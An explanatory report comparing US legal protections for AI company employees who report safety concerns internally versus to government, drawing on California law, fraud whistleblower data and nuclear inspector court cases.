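# Protecting AI employees who report safety concerns to their supervisors: internal and government channels compared

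## Whom an AI employee can tell, and what the law usually protects

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers to punish people, usually employees, for reporting wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation. These laws matter in artificial intelligence because much of what outsiders know about the most capable models comes from the companies that train them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that most of the available information about developers' practices is what developers choose to disclose. Employees who speak up are a rare exception. Whether US law protects them depends on whom they told and what they warned about, and the rules vary considerably between statutes.

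### The possible recipients

An employee who finds something dangerous can start by telling her supervisor, who may be able to fix the problem the same day but may also have approved the decision that caused it. She can bypass the supervisor by contacting a compliance office or a hotline that takes calls or written messages. She can also go to the board of directors, which can overrule the executives. A concern raised with any of these is an internal report.

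Employees who report a concern to the government can go to a regulator, a law enforcement body, an attorney general or a legislature. Unlike an engineer at a nuclear plant, an AI employee may not know even roughly which office to contact, because the United States has no AI regulator.

Outside evaluators fit neither description. They are independent organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents, using access the developer grants. In late September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord whose voluntary commitments include working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Two days later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026). The company accused them of passing confidential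 information to a third-party safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*; the three say they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Koch and his co-authors write as advocates for AI whistleblowers, and the facts remain in dispute. Still, some safety staff talk to evaluators as part of their work, which makes it hard to tell which disclosures are unauthorised.

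The last channel is the press. In the autumn of 2026, David Robinson, who had led transparency work in OpenAI's safety team, published his criticism of the company in *The Atlantic* after leaving it. *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relays the story from Bloomberg. A former employee has no job to lose, but a confidentiality agreement, which forbids disclosing company information, may still bind them.

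### Dismissal at will

A private employer in the United States can dismiss an employee for any reason or none, unless a statute or contract forbids it. California matters most here because most of the companies that develop frontier models are there, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The state's Labor Code allows either side to end a job that has no fixed term by giving notice to the other (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*).

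The rule gives little protection to an employee who raises a well-meant warning, as the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974) shows. George Geary sold steel tubing to the oil and gas industry. By his own account, which the court had to accept as true at that stage of the case, he believed that a new high-pressure casing was badly tested and dangerous. He told his superiors, who ordered him to "follow directions", but he kept raising the concern until he reached a vice-president. The company re-examined the casing, withdrew it from the market, and then dismissed him.

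The majority held that Geary had no claim, because an at-will employee cannot sue when his own legal complaint shows a plausible and legitimate reason for the dismissal and the employer has violated no clear mandate of public policy. It granted that his motives were praiseworthy but inferred that he "had made a nuisance of himself". Justice Roberts dissented, writing that an employee has a legal duty to pass on information of this kind and that the company might well have dismissed Geary for keeping quiet.

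Courts have since let some employees sue over dismissals that violate "public policy". The Supreme Court of California lets an employee sue if the employer dismissed him for refusing to do something illegal. It went further in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998), in which an inspector of aircraft parts said he lost his job for complaining to his supervisors about shipments of defective parts. FindLaw's *Employment Law Group Update* reports that the court revived his claim by five votes to two because administrative regulations can also be a source of public policy. Green had done much the same thing as Geary, and neither had gone outside the company, but Green could point to regulations.

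The law gives no such protection to a report that concerns only the employer's own affairs. In an earlier California case, *Foley*, an employee told his company that his new supervisor was under FBI investigation for embezzling from a previous employer. His public-policy claim failed because, in words quoted in *Collier v. Superior Court* (1991), a duty to disclose that "serves only the private interest of the employer" does not engage public policy. According to Advocate Magazine's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy*, California requires the policy to be fundamental, to benefit the public at large, to rest on a constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision, and to have been well established by the time of the dismissal. There may be no such provision for a new kind of AI danger. The Institute for Law & AI adds that an employee can seldom predict, even with a lawyer's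 help, how a court will apply such doctrines to her case.

### Two gates

Statutes offer firmer protection, but no federal statute covers private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Labor Department, enforces more than twenty of these laws, which cover airlines, nuclear plants, pipelines, railways, securities and other fields, but not AI. A bill written for AI employees was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

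Bommasani and colleagues note that existing protections tend to apply only when a report meets two conditions. The employee must have told a protected recipient, meaning a person or body she can't lawfully be punished for telling. The report must also have been about a protected subject, such as a breach of law or a danger to the public.

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects employees' reports to certain recipients. In the text that FindLaw publishes, these include government and law enforcement agencies, anyone with authority over the employee, such as a supervisor, and any colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation. The section does not mention journalists or outside evaluators, and it lets employers enforce their rules on trade secrets. Supervisors were added fairly recently. The 2005 text on Justia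 lists only government and law enforcement agencies, while Justia's *2014 California Code* (2014) has the longer list.

Section 1102.5 covers a narrower range of subjects, because the information must disclose a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that most state laws share this limit and name New York as the exception. Illinois appears to be another exception. In their comments on an early version of the California report, titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) cite an Illinois statute that protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety".

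"Substantial and specific danger" is a legal standard that covers serious risks to the public even if nobody has broken a law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses it too, but only for government employees. Railway workers have a similar protection for reporting a hazardous safety or security condition in good faith. The difference between these standards and California's matters for AI because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a company can release a model that violates its own safety policy and clearly puts others at risk without breaking any existing law.

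### Retaliation, reasonable belief and what a claimant can recover

Retaliation is any harm that an employer does to an employee because of a report, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. OSHA's *know your rights* defines the harm broadly, as any action that "would dissuade a reasonable employee from raising a concern". Leaving someone out of important meetings or falsely accusing them of poor performance can qualify. In OSHA's example, a worker tells her employer that she has called the agency about a fire hazard. A few days later the employer refuses her a shift swap, while her colleagues continue to swap shifts. If the employer refused because of the call, it has broken the law.

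To find that an employer retaliated, OSHA must establish that the employee engaged in an activity the statute protects, that the employer knew of or suspected the activity, that the employer took an adverse action, and that the activity caused or contributed to that action. The standard for causation varies from law to law. A report to a supervisor makes the employer's knowledge easy to prove. A confidential report to the government may leave that knowledge in doubt, which helps the employee while the report stays secret but can hurt her case afterwards.

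The reasonable belief standard protects an employee who had good grounds for her report, even if it turns out to be wrong. OSHA applies it to reports of conduct that the employee mistakenly thought unlawful, and section 1102.5 uses the wording "reasonable cause to believe". Safety testing can produce inconclusive evidence, so a law that protected only correct warnings would encourage evaluators to wait until they were sure. The employee's belief must still concern something the statute covers. Under a statute limited to violations of law, she needs reasonable grounds to think that there was a violation, and fear of a catastrophe is not enough.

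An employee who wins can usually get her job back, or money for what she lost. Depending on the statute, she sues or files a complaint with an agency. In the cases it handles, OSHA can order the employer to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and restore her benefits. The employer may contest the order, but under some statutes it must reinstate her immediately. Section 1102.5 adds a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to the employee, and lets the court award attorney's fees. The penalty is small compared with the equity that some employees of frontier developers hold. Sayidali and colleagues put one OpenAI researcher's stake at nearly $2 million.

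### A test case

An invented case, adapted from an example by the Institute for Law & AI, makes it easier to compare laws that differ in wording. An evaluator at a large AI company in California tests models for dangerous abilities. She is an ordinary employee, not a contractor. She finds that a new model gives effective help towards making a biological weapon once a user bypasses its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). She has good evidence, but the company has broken no law.

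In version A, she tells her supervisor, and the company fires her the next day, before she has contacted anyone else. In version B, she goes straight to a government body.

Both versions meet section 1102.5's requirement about who receives the report, because a supervisor and a government agency are both on the list. Both fail its requirement about what the report concerns. The Institute for Law & AI reaches the same result for its own example, because the section does not apply without a violation of some law or regulation. The evaluator might still have a public policy claim. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, thinks that an employee dismissed for disclosing a serious AI risk could win one, but the evaluator would first have to find a provision for the policy to rest on. The majority in *Geary* thought an employer's power of dismissal was especially open to abuse where the employee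 must exercise expert judgment on product safety. It stressed that Geary, a salesman, had no such role, but the evaluator does. That remark favours her, though a Pennsylvania court's aside does not bind a court in California.

### The claim and the doubts

Advocates of wider protection argue that a law protecting only reports to government misses most whistleblowers when they are most exposed. Their argument relies partly on the factual claim that people who see a danger at work mostly raise it there first, and surveys of whistleblowers provide evidence on this. They also argue that once the supervisor knows, the company has both a motive to retaliate and the power to do so, while nobody outside knows there is anything to ask about. If a statute covered dangers that break no law, but only when the employee reported them to government, the evaluator in version B would have a case and the evaluator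 in version A would not, even though she found the same thing and gave her employer an earlier chance to deal with it.

There are several reasons to hesitate over this claim. Laws that protect only government reports may be rarer than it implies, since OSHA states that the statutes it enforces generally protect internal reports as well. For AI, the limits on what a report can be about may matter more. Under section 1102.5, the evaluator's report fails the subject requirement whomever she tells. Employers also have a real interest here. Reporting dangers is an evaluator's job, and if any such report could support a lawsuit, a company might hesitate to dismiss her for poor work. The *Geary* majority worried that the threat of suits would inhibit ordinary judgments about staff. Protecting an internal report also does not by itself reduce the danger, because the company is free to ignore the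 report, whereas a government body might step in. The strength of this last point depends on whether any office is ready to receive the report. Bullock and Arnold, writing in 2025, expected that by default government would have no clear chain of command for handling one.

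## How often whistleblowers start inside the company

The claim that most whistleblowers go to their employer first is easiest to check for fraud, because the US government pays some people who report it, and the payments and lawsuits leave records. In three sets of evidence from fraud cases, roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the employees had raised the matter inside the company, or believed their superiors knew about it, before they went to the government. All three cover only people whose cases reached a government agency or a court, so they leave out anyone whose employer fixed the problem before it got that far.

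### Employees who ended up with the government

Two of the three come from the False Claims Act, which forbids submitting false claims for payment to the federal government. A private person who knows of such a fraud can sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam action, and keep part of what the government recovers. She files her complaint under seal, so the company may not know about it while the Justice Department investigates.

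For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified in 17 qui tam cases against drug manufacturers, all settled between January 2001 and March 2009. The companies had allegedly inflated the prices they reported to government programmes, paid kickbacks to doctors or marketed drugs for unapproved uses. Of the 26 whistleblowers interviewed, 22 had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of those 22 (82%) had first gone to their superiors, made a formal internal complaint or done both.

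Some tried very hard to raise the problem inside the company. One first complained to the head of the department and the national directors of sales and marketing, who dismissed the complaint, then to an executive vice-president, and eventually to the chief executive, the chief medical officer and the president. Only six of the 26 had specifically intended to bring a qui tam lawsuit. The rest came to it after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them.

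A larger count from the same year, the National Whistleblowers Center's *Impact of Qui Tam Laws on Internal Compliance* (2010), used court decisions instead of interviews. The Center, an advocacy organisation, searched a legal database for federal district court cases decided between January 2007 and mid-December 2010 in which an employee had sued under the False Claims Act's ban on retaliation. It chose retaliation cases because the employee has to show what she did to earn protection, so the court usually describes how she reported. The Center found 128 cases and dropped 21 that didn't fit or didn't show how the employee had reported. In 89.7% of the remaining 107, the employee had first gone to a supervisor or a compliance department, and in 10.3% she had gone directly to the government.

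Some employees had special reasons for reporting outside the company first. One first reported the misconduct in grand jury testimony, which he or she could hardly have discussed with the employer beforehand. Another worked in compliance at a mental health provider while federal inspectors were auditing its Medicaid billing, and learned that the company's own audit team was altering documents to hide discrepancies. The people who should have received an internal report were committing the misconduct, so the employee went to the US Attorney's Office. Five of the 107 employees worked in compliance, and this was the only one who skipped reporting internally.

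The Center made this count to answer companies' warnings that rewards would tempt employees to bypass internal compliance. At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was writing the rules for a new reward programme. The Center concluded that reward laws have "no impact whatsoever" on employees' willingness to report internally. Its data can't establish that, because every employee in the sample could hope for a reward, so there is no comparison group. The US Chamber of Commerce disputed the findings in February 2011, and the National Whistleblowers Center (2011) defended them in a letter to the SEC's chairman the following month.

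The Center also misread the drug-company study. It assumed that the four people who had not complained internally were outsiders with no internal channel, and inferred that everyone who could report internally had done so. But Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed four outsiders in addition to the 22 employees, so most of the employees complained internally but four did not. The mistake is small, but an argument about which reports the law should cover has to allow for employees who see good reason not to complain to their own company.

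Under its whistleblower programme, the SEC makes an award when someone's information leads to an enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the National Law Review, about 60% of the people who received awards in fiscal year 2021 were current or former insiders of the organisation they reported. Before going to the SEC, more than 75% of those insiders had raised their concerns internally or understood that their supervisor or compliance staff already knew of the violations.

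That wording makes the 75% figure less useful. It counts an employee who said nothing because she thought her boss already knew the same as one who complained to him and was ignored. What people tell the SEC may also be biased, since the agency can increase an award if the whistleblower took part in an internal reporting system. The 75% also covers only insiders. If 40% of award recipients were outsiders, such as investors or competitors, the internal-first group made up about 45% of all recipients.

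More recent figures are hard to find. Platt (2023), in *Going Dark(er)*, found that every SEC annual report from fiscal year 2014 through 2021 gave the share of insiders who first reported internally, but the 2022 report omitted it without explanation. He suggests several possible reasons, including that the agency was short of staff, wanted to hide something embarrassing, or had discovered that its records were unreliable. Unreliable records would cast doubt on the earlier percentages too. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) says that about 62% of the 47 people who received awards were insiders, but not how many of them had tried their employer first. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 48 recipients but doesn't give the share who were insiders or the share of insiders who first reported internally.

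Award winners are also a tiny fraction of the people who contact the SEC. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, some 12,000 of them from two people. Awards often relate to tips from earlier years, so dividing a year's awards by its tips would not give a success rate. Still, award winners are so few that their habits may be a poor guide to those of other tipsters.

### One workforce, several shares

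In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 employees of a large company have each seen serious misconduct. 400 tell nobody, 580 tell a supervisor or the compliance office, and 20 go straight to a government agency. The company fixes the problem for 300 of the 580. Another 200 give up without a fix, and the remaining 80 take their concern to the agency, which has now heard from 100 people.

The company retaliates against 40 of the 80 employees who complained internally before going to the agency, because it knows who they are. It retaliates against only 2 of the 20 who went straight to the agency, because it rarely finds out about them. All 42 sue, and nobody else does.

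| Who is counted | Number | Told the company first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw misconduct | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |
| Everyone who reported it to anyone | 600 | 580 | 97% |
| Everyone who reached the agency | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Everyone who sued over retaliation | 42 | 40 | 95% |

A survey of the workforce would find that 97% of those who reported had started inside the company, while the agency's own files would show 80%. Both figures would be correct, because the agency never hears from the 300 employees whose problem the company fixed or the 200 who gave up, all of whom started inside. A figure like the SEC's will therefore tend to understate how common internal reporting is among everyone who reports.

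Counts based on retaliation lawsuits err in the opposite direction, overstating the share of whistleblowers who start inside the company. An employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about, so employees who went quietly to the government are less likely to appear in court records. This may partly explain why the National Whistleblowers Center found a higher share than the SEC, though the two counts also cover different laws and years.

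Trends are also hard to interpret, because the share of whistleblowers who started inside can fall when the internal channel improves. *Record-Breaking Year for Whistleblowers Suggests Disconnect in Internal Reporting* (2022), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes that the share of successful insiders who had not reported internally was larger in fiscal year 2021 than before. That could reflect a disconnect, as the title suggests. But suppose the invented company improves its compliance office and fixes the problem for 340 employees instead of 300, so that only 40 go on to the agency. The agency now hears from 60 people, including 20 who never reported internally, and the share who started inside falls from 80% to 67%, even though employees used the internal channel exactly as often as before.

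Of the four shares in the table, the 97% is closest to the concern of advocates for internal protection, because a law that covers only government reports would leave out nearly everyone who speaks up. Judging by the 58%, many people may not speak up at all. A law about who can receive a report can't help them unless it also persuades them to report.

### What an internal report achieves

Employees who first report a concern inside the company may still achieve nothing. Of the 22 employees in the drug-company study, four said their company had assured them its conduct was legal, and 12 said it had dismissed their complaints and told them to do as instructed. Eleven of the 26 whistleblowers had at first refused to take part in the conduct. The company employees among those eleven reported that their performance then began to lag behind that of colleagues whose sales benefited from the schemes.

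The way Kesselheim and colleagues found their interviewees nearly guaranteed this bleak record. They began with companies that had paid to settle fraud allegations. If a manager had stopped the practice after the first complaint, there would probably have been no large settlement and nobody to interview. The study shows in detail what happens when an internal report fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens. Company hotline records would be a better guide, since they include concerns that never led to a lawsuit.

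Internal reports sometimes lead to government action. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC awarded more than $37 million to a whistleblower whose persistent internal reporting had led the employer to investigate itself and disclose the misconduct to the agency. The SEC then opened its own investigation, and the whistleblower continued to help. This was possible because the company could report itself to a regulator with power over the conduct.

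George Geary's complaints about steel casing also led his company to withdraw the product, but it then dismissed him. If the legal test were only whether the company had dealt with the problem, cases like his would count as successes, even though a report that removes a danger can ruin the person who made it.

The National Whistleblowers Center doubts compliance departments, even though it wants the law to protect people who use them. It cites Donna Boehme, a former head of compliance at BP, who said that without real commitment and strong policies such programmes often serve as "window dressing". The Center asked the SEC to require companies to track all internal complaints and show how they had resolved them. That would make reports harder to ignore, which protection from retaliation alone does not do.

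Another weakness of internal channels is that a company can handle each complaint separately. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) describes how ten more Boeing employees went public after the death of Joshua Dean, who had blown the whistle on the company. Each of the Boeing whistleblowers had observed safety hazards, but they didn't know about one another and so couldn't give a full account of the company's negligence. Wilson and colleagues think Boeing would have found it harder to dismiss the complaints if the employees had made them together. A regulator that received all the complaints could have seen the pattern, but inside a company, the only people able to see it may be managers who don't want to.

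Still, Wilson and colleagues favour internal reporting as a first step because it lets a company correct course early, without the financial and reputational damage of public disclosure. They add that whistleblowers must have somewhere else to go if the company fails to respond. They also cite evidence that whistleblowing speeds up finding and correcting problems more than external monitoring does. That evidence concerns whistleblowing in general, so it doesn't show whether reporting to a supervisor or to a government office works better.

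### Retaliation and silence

Eighteen of the 22 employees in the drug-company study said the company had pressured them in response to their complaints. For at least eight, the financial consequences were devastating. One described losing two houses, several cars and a retirement account. Thirteen of the whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems, and only two of the 22 employees still worked in the pharmaceutical industry after the settlement. None of the four outsiders reported comparable harm. Four people are too few to prove much, but the contrast is consistent with the damage coming from the employer's power over someone's job.

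These whistleblowers received net awards of $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million, after cases that lasted 4.9 years on average. Most of them still thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. An employee who loses her job a week after complaining to her supervisor has taken a similar risk, but she has no prospect of an award unless she also goes to the government.

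Among people whose disputes ended in major fraud settlements, 82% faced retaliation, but that is weak evidence about the risk of making an ordinary internal report. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2025), in *Internal Whistleblowing in the US after Digital Realty Trust v Somers*, cite research suggesting that whistleblowers who follow internal procedures are less likely to suffer retaliation. They attribute this to people increasingly seeing internal disclosure as a legitimate way to raise a concern rather than as disloyalty.

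That is plausible, and it gives employees a reason to report internally first, but many people go to the government because the company has already ignored or punished them, as several of the drug-company whistleblowers did. They would show high rates of retaliation even if the choice of recipient made no difference. The seriousness of the report matters too. A complaint about expense claims and one that could stop a product launch may both go through the same hotline, but a manager has much more reason to retaliate over the launch.

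Whatever the real rate of retaliation, the law did not reliably protect employees who suffered it. The National Whistleblowers Center reviewed published retaliation cases under the False Claims Act from 2007 to 2010 and found the courts evenly split on whether an internal report was protected. Employers had argued that it was not in all but two of the cases. By the Center's account, every court and every company lawyer agreed that contact with the government was protected. So around nine in ten of these employees had started with a kind of report that the law might not protect. The Center campaigns on this issue and picked the cases itself, but its finding fits the advocates' argument better than OSHA's general assurance that the statutes it enforces protect internal reports. Because the False Claims Act works through lawsuits, an employee learns how a court will read the statute only long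 after she has chosen whom to tell.

Silence is harder to measure than retaliation because silent employees file nothing. The National Whistleblower Center states in another report on reward programmes that a plurality of employees who know of misconduct tell no one, and that fewer than 2% are willing to report it to a government agency. The second figure measures willingness, and people may act differently when they face a real case, but it suggests that very few employees can picture themselves going straight to the government.

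Several of the drug-company whistleblowers also said that most of their colleagues were unwilling to risk their jobs by speaking up, for personal or family reasons. Most of the employees who did speak up had recently joined the company or moved to a new position when they came across the problem, and many of those who described their motive as a sense of justice were new employees who felt like outsiders. People who have worked somewhere for years may grow used to practices that would alarm a newcomer, or may have more to lose by objecting. A law that protects internal reports reduces the risk of speaking up for both new and long-serving employees, though the evidence here doesn't show by how much, or how many silent employees would respond.

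### What is known about AI employees

No public count of AI whistleblowers appears to exist, whether they reported to their employer or elsewhere. The only available data come from surveys about attitudes, which advocates have published or described without much detail.

Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of leading AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, expressed worry about their employers' approach to AI development, but he gives no numbers. Worried employees also don't necessarily have anything to report, since they can be uneasy about their company's strategy without having seen anything that a supervisor or an agency could act on.

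OAISIS/Third Opinion, an organisation that supports people with concerns about AI, ran a separate, anonymous survey of AI employees about reporting. Wilson and colleagues give early results in a report that the organisation helped to produce. Respondents did not know of channels for reporting concerns, or feared retaliation if they used the ones that existed. Wilson and colleagues quote individual answers but give no sample size or percentages, so it is unclear how many employees share these views. An anonymous survey by this kind of organisation may also attract mainly people who are already unhappy.

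One respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". OSHA's broad definition of retaliation covers some of these, but proving why someone wasn't invited to a meeting is much harder than proving that they were dismissed. Another respondent had not known of any way to report to the government and believed that doing so would have breached a confidentiality agreement. A third thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective option for an urgent and significant concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel.

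These answers suggest that AI employees may not follow the pattern in the fraud cases. If they distrust the internal channel and don't know of a government one, more of them could stay silent or leak to the press, and fewer could make either kind of protected report. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a campaign page, goes further and claims, without offering data, that AI insiders "feel completely restricted from reporting concerns internally" because they fear retaliation. That claim is hard to reconcile with the organisation's own count from 2010, in which nine out of ten employees had reported internally although half the courts would not protect them for it. However, the count could not include anyone whom fear had stopped from reporting.

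AI employees may well start inside the company at least as often as people who report fraud. People who report fraud can go to an agency that wants the information and may pay for it, whereas an AI employee whose concern doesn't involve a broken law has no obvious agency to call. Contracts can also discourage outside reporting. In a 2024 public letter, 13 current and former employees of AI companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. And for safety staff, telling a supervisor about a dangerous result is part of the job.

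That last point would make any count difficult. An evaluator may send her manager dozens of worrying test results in a year, and neither of them would call it whistleblowing until the manager told her to drop one. A survey would find that nearly all AI whistleblowers start inside if it counted every such message, but it might find hardly any whistleblowers if it counted only formal complaints. Government records would not help much. The most common categories of tip that the SEC lists for fiscal year 2025 are market manipulation, offering fraud, corporate disclosures and crypto-assets, so a warning about a dangerous model would be hard to find even if an employee framed it as a securities violation. The methods behind the fraud figures would all miss the evaluator in version A of the test case unless she sued or went to the government after her dismissal.

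## Nuclear power: inspectors who reported only to their employer

Several inspectors at American nuclear sites in the early 1980s were in a similar position to the evaluator in version A. Their employers paid them to find faults, and they lost their jobs after reporting faults to their superiors. Unlike the evaluator, they worked under a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, inspects sites and can fine companies. A federal statute also protected nuclear whistleblowers, but from 1984 until 1992 the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether it covered a worker who had told only the company.

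In 1978, Congress added a section on employees to the Energy Reorganization Act. It forbade employers to punish anyone who had started, testified in, or assisted in a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, or who had assisted in "any other action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. Congress didn't define "proceeding" or "action", so an inspector who had only written to his supervisor was protected only if a court read the section broadly.

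A worker with a claim took it to the Department of Labor, not the NRC. The department investigated, an administrative law judge heard the evidence and recommended a decision, and the Secretary of Labor decided the case. The losing side could then appeal to the federal appeals court for the region, or circuit. Courts in other circuits do not have to follow that court's rulings, so an employer could lawfully fire an inspector in one state for a report that the law protected in another.

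### Protected in Washington, unprotected in Texas

The Ninth Circuit decided the first of these cases, *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.*, in June 1984. Robert Mackowiak was an inspector for a subcontractor that was installing the heating and ventilation at a plant in Richland, Washington. When he found bad work, he put a red tag on it and filed a report. A strict inspector was expensive because nobody could resume the tagged work until the company's engineers had resolved the problem. The company called his expertise excellent but told him he had a negative and mistrustful attitude towards management. In January 1982 it laid him off ahead of inspectors with less seniority.

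Mackowiak had also talked to NRC inspectors at his home, and the company's quality assurance manager knew about it. The Secretary of Labor did not decide whether Mackowiak had lost his job because of those conversations. The Secretary ruled that the Act protected an inspector's complaints inside the company, and the court agreed. Congress had modelled the section on a mine safety law that another court had already applied to a miner's complaints to his employer. The judges thought the argument was even stronger for nuclear inspectors, since NRC regulations required companies to give them the authority and "organizational freedom" to identify problems. The court reasoned that everything inspectors did was in a real sense part of an NRC proceeding, because they had a duty to enforce the NRC's rules.

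Six months later the Fifth Circuit's *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984) went the other way. Charles Atchison inspected welds for Brown & Root, the main contractor at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The case turned on three reports from the spring of 1982:

- He reported defects in welds near the ones he was responsible for. A superior told him that Brandt, the manager in charge, thought he was exceeding his job, but a reinspection confirmed some of the defects.
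- He joined a team that mapped defects in another set of welds. Brandt thought the number impossibly high, and the company took Atchison off the team. It later emerged that Brandt had ordered the wrong inspection standard.
- He drafted a report that inspectors working for the plant's owner were not properly qualified, and left it for a superior with a note offering to discuss it. The draft reached Brandt along with a recommendation to promote Atchison, and managers took the note as an attempt to bargain.

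Brandt wrote that Atchison "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company fired him.

The administrative law judge found that Atchison had lied on his job application and falsified documents, and she would believe nothing he said without corroboration. She still concluded that he had filed the reports in good faith and that the company had fired him for filing them. The Secretary mostly upheld her decision but refused to reinstate him because he had falsified his qualifications.

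The Fifth Circuit set the order aside because it held that the Act did not protect the reports. The judges said that a general phrase following a list normally means something similar to the items on the list, so "action" had to mean something like an official proceeding. They noted that Congress had expressly covered complaints to the employer when it amended the mine safety law in 1977, but had not done so in the nuclear section a year later. Under the Act, corporate officers could also be penalized for failing to report violations. The court read the whistleblower section as protecting employees who informed the government when those officers did not, so an employee who had no contact with "a competent organ of government" had no claim.

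According to a footnote in the opinion, Atchison's own lawyer said at the hearing that the company fired him for threatening to go to the NRC, not for his reports. No evidence suggested that the managers responsible for the firing knew of any threat. The Act covered employees who were "about to" start a proceeding, so a threat his managers had heard might have helped him more than the reports did.

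### The inspector in Kansas

James Wells inspected equipment at the Wolf Creek plant for Kansas Gas & Electric. The Tenth Circuit's *Kansas Gas & Electric Company v. Brock* (1985) recounts that he reported safety problems in June 1983 and learned the same day that he was losing his job because he could not get along with his co-workers. He protested that this was a pretext, and his superiors gave him a second chance. In August he filed another safety report. His supervisor then told him that the company could not verify some of his qualifications and gave him 48 hours to document them. He missed the deadline, and the company fired him. He had the papers within two weeks, but the company would not take him back. It had kept other people in similar jobs despite having trouble verifying their backgrounds.

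Wells contacted the NRC only after he was fired, and it referred him to the Department of Labor. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule he would have called too late, because the call could not have been the reason for his firing. The US Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* records a 1994 decision that a complaint made to the NRC only after the dismissal does not count as protected activity.

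The Tenth Circuit upheld the order to reinstate Wells with back pay and called the Fifth Circuit's interpretation incorrect. The judges said inspectors like Wells served as the "eyes and ears of the NRC" because they were always on site and took over much of the work of federal inspectors. The NRC's regulations protected employees even if no formal proceeding followed. The court also drew the opposite conclusion from the mine safety law. It said Congress had added the express words in 1977 because some courts had misunderstood what the older wording, which the nuclear section followed, already meant.

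The Fifth Circuit's view is the more natural reading of ordinary English, but it has practical problems. It would let a company dismiss an internal complainer with impunity as long as it acted before he reached an agency, a result the Eleventh Circuit described as "preemptive retaliation" in *Bechtel Construction Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1995). It would also push cautious employees to call the NRC about problems that a foreman could fix in an afternoon.

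### Seven words in the 1992 amendment

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Kansas case in 1986, which left the appeals courts divided. By October 1992, when Congress rewrote the section, appeals courts in five circuits had sided with the employees and only the Fifth had not. In the text on OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)* page, the list of protected employees now begins with one who "notified his employer of an alleged violation" of the nuclear statutes. The next item covers an employee who refuses to do something those statutes forbid, if he has told the employer why it is illegal.

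In the US Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), department staff wrote that the amendment appeared to reject the Fifth Circuit's view that internal complaints were not covered, but warned that it did so only for nuclear workers. The Fifth Circuit had seemed to stand by that view in a case under the Clean Air Act, and the amendment did not change that law. A similar dispute in finance later reached the Supreme Court in Digital Realty v. Somers.

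The new wording makes clear who can receive a report but still limits what the report can be about. According to the US Department of Labor digest, to be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the company may be breaching nuclear safety standards, but does not have to cite a particular rule. An AI law with the same wording would not protect the evaluator in the test case, whose company has broken no law, unless a court interpreted a vaguer phrase broadly enough to cover her.

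Congress also extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 30 days to 180 and addressed delays in granting relief. One worker, Carolyn Larry, had waited almost five years between the judge's decision in her favour and the Secretary's order. Since 1992 the Secretary has had to order reinstatement and back pay as soon as the judge recommends them, without waiting for a final decision.

### A strong regulator was not enough

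The NRC had fined Kansas Gas & Electric before Wells was dismissed, and the company had set up his inspection team partly in response. But the commission still relied on inspectors the company could fire. There is therefore a case for protecting internal reports even where employees have a regulator to report to. A regulator that gets much of its information through a company's own inspectors has reason to care what happens to them before they contact it.

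The Fifth Circuit accepted that its ruling might have some remote effect on the information the government receives. But it thought more protection was less necessary because Congress had already written detailed rules for the industry and made officers responsible for reporting violations. That argument is much weaker for AI, which has no comparable federal regulation.

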